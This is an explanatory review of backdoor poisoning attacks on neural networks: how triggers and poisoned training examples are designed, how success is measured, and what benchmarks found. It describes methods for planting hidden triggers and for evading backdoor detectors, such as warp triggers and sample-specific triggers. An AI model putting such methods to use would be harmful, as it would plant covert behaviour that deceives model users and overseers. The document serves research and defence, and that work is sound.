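# Backdoor attacks on neural networks: what experiments showed and how theory began to explain it

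## What is a backdoor attack, and when does it count as a success?

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model give an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and behave normally on every other input. The trigger can be a patch of pixels in a photograph, a phrase in a document or a faint sound in a recording. Most of the research concerns neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Outsiders can interfere with this process because the examples often come from strangers and many owners have another company do the training. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described one of the first such attacks, and for some years afterwards researchers mostly built attacks and measured them.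 *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proposed a formal framework and noted that little theory explained why the attacks worked.

### An attack on pictures of digits

Suppose a company wants to train a classifier on 10,000 labelled pictures of handwritten digits, a thousand of each. An attacker picks 100 pictures of digits other than zero, paints a small white square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changes their labels to "0". These 100 pictures are the poisoned examples, and zero is the target label. The company then trains on the whole collection in the usual way. The classifier labels new pictures about as accurately as it would have without the attack, but if someone paints the same white square on a new picture of a seven, a three or a nine, it labels the picture "0".

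Backdoors also work in models other than deep networks. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran nearly this experiment on 8,000 training pictures, but with a square of 3 × 3 pixels and a larger share of poisoned pictures, at least 5%. At that rate, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) classified 94.80% of 2,000 ordinary test pictures correctly, against 94.75% for a forest trained on clean data, a difference of one picture. The poisoned forest labelled every stamped picture of another digit as a zero. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in use, labelled 98.56% of them as zeros.

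### Adversarial examples, spoiled data and hidden code

An adversarial example is also an altered input that causes a wrong answer, but it exploits a weakness the model already has. The attacker searches for a small change to the input after training is over. Gu and colleagues liken such inputs to bugs in a model nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor attacker introduces the fault. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test inputs.

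Measuring a backdoor's success requires a comparison with a clean model, because some patterns push even a clean model towards the target label. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) tested triggers computed in much the same way as adversarial perturbations. When these triggers were added to inputs, a classifier trained on clean data gave the target label 41% to 76% of the time, depending on which network was used to compute them. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the range was 82% to 97%. Only the increase from poisoning, which averaged 34 percentage points, is evidence of a backdoor.

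Other attackers poison data only to make a model less accurate. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls this an availability attack, and it shows in the model's ordinary accuracy. When Khan and Abusaqer gave random wrong labels to 20% of their training pictures, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. With the backdoor, which put the white square and the label "0" on 20% of the pictures, it fell only to 89.80%.

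The name comes from ordinary software, where a backdoor is a piece of code, such as a hidden master password, that a programmer can in principle find by reading the source. A backdoored network usually runs the same program as a clean one and differs only in its weights. Gu and colleagues explain that the user normally fixes the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and has to find weights that make the given network both perform its normal task and recognize the trigger. However, Vassilev and colleagues also list attacks that alter the architecture.

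### What the attacker can reach

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) sorts attackers into three groups: those who only poison the training data, those who also interfere with the training process, and those who modify the finished model.

An attacker with access to data alone might post doctored pictures on the web for someone to collect. If the attacker also controls the labels, as in the digit example, this is a dirty-label attack. If somebody else does the labelling, the attacker must use pictures whose labels will look correct, for instance by putting the trigger on genuine zeros. This is a clean-label attack, and it typically needs more poisoned examples. An outside company that does the training can also choose the loss function (the formula that scores the model's mistakes) and the training settings so that the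 model learns the backdoor more easily. Somebody who holds the finished weights can edit them without poisoning any data, and then pass the model on.

The attacker's access also determines what a defender can examine. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, point out that a trainer who receives poisoned data can search it, while a customer of a dishonest trainer has only the finished model and the inputs that arrive later. Most of the mathematical work assumes the weakest attacker, who has access only to the data. A proof that this attacker can succeed also applies to stronger ones, but a proof that this attacker must fail doesn't rule out attacks by someone who can edit the weights.

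### The four quantities

Suppose the company in the digit example has 1,000 test pictures, 100 of each digit, and its classifier labels 950 of them correctly. Someone then stamps the white square on the 900 pictures that don't show a zero, and the classifier labels 873 of them "0".

| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Poison fraction, π | share of the n training examples that the attacker has added or altered | 100 of 10,000, or 1% |
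| Trigger strength, α | how far the trigger moves an input along a direction v of length 1 | 3 |
| Clean accuracy | share of test inputs without the trigger that the model labels correctly | 950 of 1,000, or 95% |
| Attack success rate | share of triggered test inputs, not already of the target class, that receive the target label | 873 of 900, or 97% |

A picture is a list of pixel brightnesses between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A 3 × 3 white square on a black corner adds 1 to nine of them, so the change has length √9 = 3, which is the trigger's strength α. The direction v is the list with 1/3 at those nine pixels and 0 everywhere else, and stamping the trigger on a picture x gives x + αv. A grey square of half the brightness has the same v and α = 1.5. Most of the mathematics assumes this form, although some triggers, such as a slight warping of the whole image, do not fit it.

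Papers differ in how they count the poison fraction. The 100 pictures are 1% of the whole training set, but about 9% of the pictures now labelled "0", since 1,000 genuine zeros also carry that label. If the attacker had taken only threes, the 100 pictures would be 10% of the threes. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) counts over the whole training set. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) counts only within the source class, the class whose examples the attacker alters. With two classes of equal size, an attack with π = 1% by the first count has π = 2% by the second.

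The success rate has to leave out test pictures that already show the target. A classifier with no backdoor will correctly read nearly every stamped zero as a zero, so if the 100 zeros stayed in the test, it would have a success rate of about 10%. A backdoor that worked on half of the other 900 pictures would score 55% instead of 50%. With only two classes, half the test inputs already belong to the target, and a classifier with no backdoor would score about 50%. Guo and colleagues include the exclusion in their definition, and Khan and Abusaqer apply it. The glossary in the survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) does not include it. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) applies it only in a control test, in which the researchers stamp inputs with a wrong trigger and hope for a success rate of zero. Success rates from different papers are therefore not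 always comparable.

If an attack is meant to make a model classify triggered digits as zeros, a clean model will still have an attack success rate above 0%, even when real zeros are excluded from the test, because it misclassifies some sevens as zeros. A fair comparison therefore tests the same triggered inputs on a model trained without poisoned data.

A strong trigger is easier to see, and a large number of poisoned examples is easier to notice, so an attacker has reason to keep both trigger strength and poison fraction low. Seddik and Seddik combine the two in a budget curve, which gives the smallest trigger strength that reaches a chosen success rate, such as 90%, at each poison fraction.

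### Two goals, and the check that misses them

The attacker wants a high success rate on triggered inputs and no visible change in the model's behavior on clean ones. Gu and colleagues explain the need for secrecy with the example of a customer who tests the delivered model on a private set of examples and rejects it if its accuracy falls below an agreed figure. A backdoored model passes because none of the test inputs carries the trigger, so its behavior on triggered inputs doesn't affect the measured accuracy.

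Accuracy on the training data doesn't reveal the backdoor either. A model can easily fit the attacker's labels by learning that a white square in the corner means zero, because no clean picture has that square. Random wrong labels would be harder to fit, since they conflict with the labels of similar pictures. As Manoj and Blum observe, the backdoored model has low error on both the poisoned training set and clean test data. The customer could expose the backdoor by testing with the right trigger, but would have to guess it. On a picture of 28 × 28 pixels, there are about 350,000 combinations of pattern and position for black-and-white patterns of 3 × 3 pixels alone.

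The success rate an attack needs depends on how success is defined, and theoretical papers define it differently. Manoj and Blum let the attacker choose a tolerated error ε and a failure probability δ. The attack succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained classifier gives the target label to at least a fraction 1 − ε of triggered inputs from the other class. The attacker also wants the classifier to do well on clean data. Wang and colleagues instead consider what happens as the training set grows. They count an attack as successful if the poisoned model's expected loss, both on clean inputs and on triggered inputs, shrinks at least as fast as a clean model's loss on clean inputs. This definition does not determine whether a 97% success rate on a single trained model counts as a success.

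### The same attack in two dimensions

Most theorems about backdoors concern simpler data than pictures. Suppose each input is a point (x₁, x₂) in the plane and belongs to one of two classes, source or target.

**Empirical risk minimisation** means choosing, from a given family of models, the one with the lowest average loss on the training set. Suppose the training set has ten points: five target points at (3, 0), four source points at (−3, 0), and one source point that the attacker has moved up to (−3, 4) and labelled "target". The rule "target if x₁ > 0" gets one of the ten wrong, and the rule "target if x₁ + x₂ > 0" gets none wrong. Between these two, minimising the average loss selects the second, as intended, but that rule contains a backdoor. It still classifies unmoved points correctly, but it classifies any source point at (−3, 0) as a target once someone moves it up by 4.

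Both rules are **linear classifiers**. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score, and chooses a class by whether the score is positive. Its boundary in the plane is a straight line. Adding the trigger αv changes every input's score by the same amount, α(w · v), where w is the list of weights. With w = (1, 0), an upward trigger doesn't change the score. With w = (1, 1) and α = 4, it raises the source point's score from −3 to 1. An attack on a linear classifier therefore works by tilting w towards v.

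Real data scatter. The standard model for this is **two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance**: each class is a bell-shaped cloud around its own centre, and both clouds have the same shape and orientation, which the covariance matrix Σ describes. The centres lie at μ and −μ, and poisoning adds a third cloud. With π counted over the whole set, the training data look like this:

| Cloud | Centre | Label | Share | Centre in the example |
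|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean target | μ | target | 1/2 | (3, 0) |
| Clean source | −μ | source | 1/2 − π | (−3, 0) |
| Poisoned | −μ + αv | target | π | (−3, 4) |

Flynn and colleagues and Seddik and Seddik both use this model, apart from differences in how they count π and a swap of signs. Wang and colleagues let the attacker move points of either class. Their small example uses the centres in the table, with a variance of 3 along the horizontal axis and 1/2 along the vertical. The best clean classifier is the vertical line through the origin. Each centre lies 3/√3 ≈ 1.73 standard deviations from this line, which gives a clean accuracy of 95.8%. An upward trigger has no effect on that classifier, so without poisoning the trigger's success rate equals the ordinary error rate, 4.2%.

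The vertical axis in this example is the **low-variance direction**, along which clean data hardly vary. A trigger of strength 4 moves a point by 5.7 standard deviations vertically but only 2.3 horizontally. An upward trigger moves the poisoned cloud to where there are almost no clean points. A rightward trigger moves it to (1, 0), among the target points. A clean classifier already labels that spot "target", so no poisoning is needed and there is no backdoor. The example slightly favors the upward trigger, because the vertical axis has low variance and is also unrelated to the difference between the classes. Two dimensions are too few to separate these advantages.

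A linear classifier works directly with the coordinates it receives, while a neural network first computes features from them. In the **lazy regime**, these features stay almost as they were at the random start, and training in effect adjusts only how the model weighs them. In **feature learning**, the features adapt to the data. Seddik and Seddik study this difference using a linear classifier with one extra feature, the square of the input's position along some direction u. If u is horizontal, the feature is x₁², which averages 12 in all three clouds and so doesn't help detect the trigger. A lazy model that starts with u horizontal keeps it that way, and can respond to the trigger only through its linear part. If training can turn u to the vertical, the feature becomes x₂², which averages 0.5 for clean points and 16.5 for triggered ones.

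## How were the attacks designed?

Neural-network backdoors go back to at least 2013, but *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* dates the surge of work to 2017, when Gu and colleagues published their attack. Over the next five years, most new designs fixed a weakness in an older one, such as a trigger that was easy to see, poisoned pictures with obviously false labels, or the need for the attacker to run the training. Most of the results below come from image classifiers of that period, which were far smaller than current models.

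### Stickers on digits and stop signs

Gu and colleagues poisoned training data so that standard classifiers learned to detect a trigger. They first tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom-right corner, which they had checked was dark in clean pictures. They trained a network for each of the 90 combinations of source and target digit. With the one-pixel trigger, every network gave the target label to at least 99.91% of triggered pictures, and the error on clean pictures never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. A single white pixel on black has a trigger strength of 1, a third that of a 3 × 3 white square.

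For a more realistic test, the researchers used 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The three backdoored networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. But the network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, down from 88.3%, and a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

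Gu and colleagues then searched the networks for parts that detected the trigger. In the digit networks, they found filters in the first layer that seemed to respond to the trigger. A sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in a later layer became active when the sticker was present.

They tested the importance of these neurons in a retraining experiment. They kept the early layers of the American network and retrained the later ones on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a user who downloaded the network might. The new network has different classes, so the target label no longer exists and the trigger can only lower accuracy. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network retrained from one without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the sticker alone did little harm. When the researchers multiplied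 the weights leading into the suspect neurons by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% with the trigger and 68.3% without it. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened version.

The neurons were evidently part of the backdoor, but they must also have responded to some clean Swedish signs. If they had been active only when the trigger was present, as Gu and colleagues described them, the change would not have affected clean accuracy.

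### Fewer poisoned pictures and fainter triggers

In these experiments the attacker ran the training and could add as many poisoned pictures as necessary. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a weaker attacker who knows neither the model nor the training data and can add only a few pictures to that data. They tested the attack on face recognition, using about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people.

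Their attack with the fewest poisoned examples uses a single photograph as the trigger. The attacker adds five slightly noisy copies of it to the training set, all labelled with another person's name. In ten trials, the trained network always gave that name to the photograph and to new noisy copies of it. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning. The researchers explained the result by citing earlier evidence that large networks can fit almost any training data. They expected the network to generalise to the new copies because these came from the same distribution as the poisoned ones. This backdoor works only for pictures very close to the original.

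The researchers blended a pattern into the whole picture to get a trigger that works on anybody's face. At a blend ratio of 20%, each pixel keeps 80% of its value and takes 20% of the pattern's. This moves a picture x by 0.2(k − x), where k is the pattern. The direction depends on the picture, so the form x + αv fits only roughly. The attacker can use a faint blend in the training data, where somebody might notice it, and a stronger one at test time. When random noise was blended at 20% into 115 training pictures, the attack succeeded 53.74% of the time on test pictures with the same blend and 97.43% of the time on test pictures with a 50% blend.

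Those 115 pictures are about 0.02% of the training set. But the average person in the collection has fewer than 500 pictures, so 115 poisoned ones would make up about a fifth of the pictures labeled with that person's name.

The researchers also tried glasses as triggers, making them faint in the training pictures and fully visible in the test. With 57 poisoned pictures, purple sunglasses gave a success rate above 90%, while large black-framed reading glasses gave 7.25%. The researchers suggested that sunglasses cover more of the face around the eyes, which makes them easier to learn. This remained a guess, because the two pairs also differ in colour and shape. They then tested real glasses on five friends. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned pictures were enough for two of the friends to succeed from every angle. The other three did not reach 100% even with 200.

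The number of poisoned pictures needed also depended on the network, in a way that was harder to explain. The researchers repeated the attack on VGG-Face, which others had already trained on clean faces, and retrained only its last layer. With a cartoon of Hello Kitty as the trigger, the attack now needed 1,154 poisoned pictures to reach a success rate of 92.70%, whereas 230 had been enough for 95.70% on a different network trained from scratch. The random-noise pattern still needed very few, reaching 99.86% on VGG-Face with 11 pictures.

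### Triggers computed from the model

If some triggers suit a network better than others, an attacker with a copy of the network can search for a good one. Liu, Ma and colleagues presented such an attack in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018). In their scenario, the attacker downloads a trained model without its training data and wants to publish an altered version.

"Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks" argued that an arbitrary logo affects most neurons slightly and none strongly, so tying it to the target label would require large weight changes that would damage normal behaviour. The attacker therefore chooses only the trigger's shape and computes its colours to excite a particular neuron inside the network. A short period of further training then links that neuron to the target label. The attacker does not have the original training data and instead uses artificial inputs that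 the model confidently assigns to each class.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to networks for face, speech and age recognition, sentence classification, and simulated driving. On the face network, the attack succeeded on 95.5% of pictures from the original dataset and 100% of faces from another collection, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 78.0% to 75.4%. In the driving simulator, the trigger was a roadside billboard. It raised the steering error from 0.018 to 0.393, and the car left the road.

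Liu and colleagues also described designs that had failed. In one, they continued training the face network on an unrelated collection of faces, each with the trigger added. The network then responded to the trigger on 99% of pictures from that collection, but on only 36% of pictures from its original dataset. They concluded that this kind of training changes the weights too little to override what the network had already learned about the people in the original dataset.

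Unlike Chen and colleagues in their sunglasses experiment, they tested their main assumption. A trigger computed for a well-connected neuron succeeded 91.6% of the time. One computed for a randomly chosen neuron, which the trigger failed to excite, succeeded 47.4% of the time and reduced clean accuracy more. In another comparison, a trigger aimed directly at the output for the target label succeeded 18.7% of the time, against 100% for one aimed at an inner neuron. These results support the idea that the choice of neuron matters, although each comparison is a single example from the face network.

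Researchers proposed other explanations after seeing the results. A trigger shaped like the Apple logo succeeded on 95.5% of the original pictures, but a watermark trigger spread across the whole image succeeded on 59.1%. Liu and colleagues attributed the difference to pooling, in which the network keeps only the largest value in each small region, so a thinly spread signal may get lost. They did not report testing a different kind of pooling.

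### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

A frog labelled "bird" looks wrong to anyone who checks the picture, however faint the trigger. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed that an inspector can find some of these mislabelled pictures without checking many. They hid 100 poisoned pictures among the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. They then trained a classifier on 1,024 clean pictures and ranked the whole training set by how badly each label fitted the classifier's predictions. The top 300 included about 20 of the poisoned pictures.

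The obvious remedy is a clean-label attack, which puts the trigger on ordinary, correctly labeled pictures of the target class. Turner and colleagues found that this hardly works. Even with the trigger on 1,250 of a class's 5,000 pictures, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. With false labels, about 75 poisoned pictures had been enough for a very effective attack. They explained that if a picture shows a bird and is labeled "bird", the network can classify it correctly from the bird and has little need to rely on the trigger.

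Turner and colleagues therefore made the poisoned pictures hard to classify while keeping them recognisable to people. One method used an image-generating network to shift each picture slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, added a small adversarial perturbation, computed on a separate classifier. In both cases, the researchers then added the trigger and left the correct labels unchanged. When they altered 75 pictures with the second method (1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the training set), the success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. Clean accuracy did not visibly change.

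They tested this explanation more directly than most designers did, by measuring the network's loss on the poisoned pictures during training, with and without the trigger. With the trigger, the loss was as low as on clean pictures, and often lower. Without it, the loss stayed high to the end of training, so the network had learned to rely on the trigger rather than on the content of these pictures.

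The researchers changed the explanation somewhat after a second experiment, in which they added random noise to the poisoned pictures instead of the computed perturbation. A little noise made the attack stronger, but a lot made it fail, even though very noisy pictures are the hardest to classify. Turner and colleagues concluded that the picture must still contain strong features that the trigger has to override. If the network sees the trigger only on pictures with almost no content, a weak link between trigger and label is enough during training, and the content of an ordinary picture later outweighs that link.

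Many people train networks on randomly flipped and cropped copies of their pictures, which can move or remove a trigger in one corner. This made the attack almost useless. When the researchers put the trigger in all four corners, the attack worked again, and it succeeded more often with the flips and crops than without them. They suspected that flipping and cropping make the task harder, which encourages the network to rely on the trigger.

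### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

The poisoned pictures of Turner and colleagues have believable labels, but a careful inspector could still find the trigger in them. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed the trigger from the training data altogether. Each of their poisoned pictures looks like an ordinary member of the target class and is correctly labeled, but the features that the network computes from it resemble those of a source picture with the trigger. When the victim trains the network to give these features the target label, pictures that contain the trigger tend to get that label too.

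In the main experiment, the victim takes a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and retrains its last layer to tell two classes apart. The training set has 800 clean pictures of each class and 100 poisoned ones, so π is about 6% of the whole set, or 11% of the pictures with the target label. The trigger is a coloured patch that covers less than 2% of the picture. Over ten pairs of classes, the retrained networks correctly classified 98.2% of clean pictures but 43.7% of source pictures with the patch. A clean network classified 98.7% of the same patched pictures correctly. Because there are two classes, every misclassified source picture gets the target label, so the attack's success rate was 56.3%.

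This is far below the rates that Gu and colleagues reported, but more because of the set-up than because of the hidden trigger. When Saha and colleagues used openly patched pictures with false labels in the same experiment, they got 57.6%. With 400 poisoned pictures, the hidden trigger reached 78.6% and the openly patched pictures 77.7%. The attack was weaker when the patch had to work on every class. Among 20 classes, it produced the target label 30.7% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

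The design assumes that the victim's training leaves the features nearly unchanged, as in the lazy regime, an assumption the researchers stated and tested. If the features change, a poisoned picture may no longer resemble a triggered one. A version of the attack that used features from an earlier layer had a success rate of 49.6% when the victim retrained only the last layer and 35.4% when the victim retrained the last three.

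Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) found in *Sleeper Agent* that the attack does not work on networks trained from scratch, where all the features form during training. Their own hidden-trigger attack matches gradients, the directions in which training examples push the weights, instead of features. The attacker makes the poisoned pictures push the weights in much the same direction as openly triggered examples would. Since this direction changes as a network learns, the attacker also retrains a model while preparing the pictures. They report that theirs was the first hidden-trigger attack to succeed on networks trained from scratch, including on ImageNet.

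### Triggers that people overlook

A hidden trigger is absent from the training data, but the attacker still has to show it to the finished model. Saha and colleagues accepted a visible patch at that stage because they thought an attacker cares more about applying the trigger easily than about hiding it. Other designers tried to make the trigger invisible.

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, used a slight warping of the whole picture as the trigger, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched unevenly. They assumed that people are bad at noticing small distortions of shape and that networks are good at it. Their attacker controls the training. When 10% of the training pictures were warped, the attack succeeded 98.78% to 99.86% of the time on four datasets of digits, everyday objects, traffic signs and faces.

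They tested the first half of the assumption on 40 people, after explaining to them how the attack works. Each person looked at 25 ordinary traffic signs and 25 altered ones and judged which were genuine. With warped signs, their answers were wrong 28.0% of the time, against at most 7.7% for four older kinds of trigger. The warp was much harder to spot than the older triggers, but it was still some way from invisible, since random guesses would have been wrong half the time. People noticed it most often on signs with a round or straight edge.

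The second half of the assumption was wrong at first. Nguyen and Tran trained networks in the usual way and got high success rates. They then applied a detection method that searches for the smallest pattern that makes a network assign any picture to the target class, and it found a few scattered dots. The networks had learned the tiny traces that warping leaves in individual pixels and had ignored the warp itself.

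To prevent this, the researchers added pictures with other, randomly altered warps and kept their correct labels, so that only the chosen warp predicted the target. The success rate was almost the same as when the networks had learned something other than the intended trigger, but the detection method no longer flagged the networks. On the object pictures, the networks also classified randomly warped images correctly 93.55% of the time, nearly as often as clean ones.

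In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) argued that most existing backdoor defences work because every poisoned picture carries the same trigger, so a defender can look for what the pictures have in common. They therefore gave each picture its own trigger. A separate network hides a short text in the picture as faint noise that depends on both the picture and the text. The researchers expected the victim's network to learn to link the hidden text to the target label, even though no two noise patterns are the same.

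Li and colleagues assume an attacker who has access only to the data and poisons 10% of it. Their experiments used 100,000 training pictures from 200 ImageNet classes and a set of faces of 100 people. They also ran the attack against six defences and report that it remained effective.

Invisible triggers have drawbacks for the attacker. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* points out that they tend to resemble added noise, so methods that clean up adversarial examples might remove them. The attacker also can't use just any convenient object, such as a pair of glasses, as the trigger. The warp is sturdier than this suggests. When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone, the network still gave the target label to 96% of them. Later designers tried quite different signals. The attacks listed in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses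 in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) include physical triggers that depend on temperature and attacks on lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

### Changing the weights directly

All these attacks use training to create the backdoor, even when the attacker starts with a finished model. The threat model of Gu and colleagues also allowed a dishonest trainer to set weights by hand. They did this when they strengthened the suspect neurons in their sign network, but it only amplified a backdoor that training had already produced.

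Liu and colleagues had tried to build a backdoor by hand. They stamped an arbitrary logo on some pictures, looked for neurons in the face network that reacted to it, and increased the weights between those neurons and the output. The altered network scored 65% on clean pictures and 64% on stamped ones, which they considered a failure. Many neurons had reacted slightly to the logo, but none strongly. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, later proposed an attack that needs no retraining on poisoned data.

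*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attack that changes only the weights of a trained network, with success rates above 96% on four datasets and four architectures. Its designers assumed that some neurons in a trained network hardly affect its ordinary accuracy, so an attacker can make them respond to the trigger instead. This assumption is easy to check on a given network by switching a neuron off and measuring the accuracy again.

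The result separates the question of whether a network's weights can hold a backdoor at all from the question of whether training on poisoned data will lead to such weights, which poisoning experiments mix together.

### Intuition, trial and a success rate

The designers all started with an intuition about what a network learns easily or what a person fails to notice, then adjusted the attack until it worked. Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings in some of their digit experiments before the training error would settle. Nobody calculated beforehand how many poisoned pictures an attack would need. Chen and colleagues tried between 57 and 1,154 in most of their experiments, Turner and colleagues between 20 and 5,000, and Saha and colleagues between 50 and 400 in their two-class tests, and each group reported which numbers were enough.

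The main evidence that a design worked was its success rate on a few datasets. Some groups also tested why their attacks worked, most thoroughly Turner and colleagues, but their answers were qualitative. They could say that a network relies more on the trigger when the pictures are harder to classify, but not how hard a given number of pictures must be for the attack to succeed. Anyone using a different trigger or network therefore had to run the experiment again.

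## How were the attacks tested, and what patterns did the tests find?

In a typical test of a backdoor attack, researchers poison a fixed share of a small image dataset, usually CIFAR-10, train one kind of network on it, and report the clean accuracy and the attack success rate. This setup has changed little. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), which presents a newer attack on image classifiers, tests several networks and datasets, but its default is still CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. By default, it poisons 0.01% of the training images, or five of 50,000.

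### What the usual test leaves out

Tests on small images take little compute, but they reveal little about how attacks work on larger ones. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain small images, while only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet collection. Most papers tested their defence only against attacks that used false labels and simple visible patches.

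Other settings vary widely. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics*, tabulated the settings of 19 attack papers. Poison fractions ranged from 0.5% to 50%, and trigger sizes from a single pixel to a quarter of the picture, so a 95% success rate at one end of these ranges is not directly comparable to the same rate at the other.

A single success rate also doesn't show how much results vary between runs. Training starts from random weights, and the attacker usually chooses at random which pictures to poison. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, note that an attack's success often varies greatly from one repeat to the next. They also compared four rules for choosing the pictures. With π = 1%, the choice of rule clearly mattered, and random selection was one of the two better rules. With π = 10%, most rules did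 about equally well.

An attack is also usually tested only at the end of training, although many users retrain a model they have downloaded. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested attacks after such retraining. On CIFAR-10, a plain patch attack succeeded 72.4% of the time before retraining, 72.3% when the user kept the downloaded network fixed and trained only a new classifier on top, and 30.4% when the user retrained everything.

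### One attack, many success rates

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the original tests of several poisoning attacks, including the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues and the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues. They changed one component at a time and showed how much these details matter. Most of their results are averages over 100 trials with randomly drawn classes and pictures. A trial succeeds only if a single patched test picture gets the attacker's label.

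The test of the clean-label attack used a narrow ResNet, trained from scratch on a CIFAR-10 training set containing 500 poisoned pictures (π = 1%), each with a 3 × 3 patch in one corner.

| Change to the original test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 86% |
| ResNet-18 instead of the narrow network | 80% |
| 5 × 5 patch | 97% |
| A different 3 × 3 patch | 2% |
| Half the permitted change to each pixel of a poisoned picture | 10% |
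| Standardised pixel values, random flips and crops | 1% |
| Network already trained on another collection | 2% |

Nobody could have predicted the results in the other rows from the 86%. The result for the different patch is the most surprising, because the poison fraction and trigger size stayed the same. The drop to 1% confirms what Turner and colleagues had found for a trigger in one corner, but it doesn't apply to their four-corner version.

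Small differences between these success rates mean little, because with 100 trials the standard error is around 3 to 5 percentage points for most of them. The unchanged clean-label attack succeeded 86% of the time in one experiment and 92% in a separate one with about 50 trials, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The same researchers also found that the poison fraction alone is a poor measure of the attacker's budget. They kept π at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 pictures to 50,000, so the number of poisoned pictures grew from 5 to 500. The clean-label attack's success rate was 6% with 5 poisoned pictures and 4% with 200, then rose to 30% with 300, 68% with 400 and 92% with 500. The hidden-trigger attack's success rate rose earlier and more gradually, from 26% with 5 poisoned pictures to 55% with 100, and then levelled off. The success rate of a third attack, which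 uses no trigger, fell from 100% to 26%. Because the amount of clean data grew as well, the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the number of poisoned pictures, but it does show that papers should report n alongside π.

### The larger comparisons

Other studies tested many combinations of settings to look for patterns. *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* (Koffas, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared triggers in pictures, film reviews and recordings of spoken words. The table compares its design with those of the other benchmarks.

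| Benchmark | Who trains the model | What the researchers varied | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | the victim | one component of each test at a time | usually 100 trials per setting |
| Pang and colleagues | the attacker | 8 attacks, 12 defences, 3 architectures | 10 models per setting |
| Koffas | the victim, in the main tests | trigger size, position and shape, 3 networks for each kind of data | 3 runs per setting |
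| Abad, Tajalli and colleagues | the victim, starting from a pre-trained network | trigger size, position and colour, poison fraction, 4 architectures | 11,120 backdoored models, 5 runs per setting |
| Wu and colleagues | depends on the attack | 12 attacks, 16 defences, 5 poison fractions, 4 architectures | 11,492 pairs of attack and defence |

These studies overlap less than their size suggests. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues tested three attacks but varied size, position and colour only for the plain patch, so 10,800 of their 11,120 models used that attack. Koffas also worked on that project, so the two studies are not fully independent.

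### More poisoned examples

Attack success usually rises with the poison fraction π. Wu and colleagues found this for most of their twelve attacks when they raised π from 0.1% to 10% without any defence. Koffas found the same, as did several designers who tested their own attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues also report a rise for poisoning attacks in general, though usually a small one.

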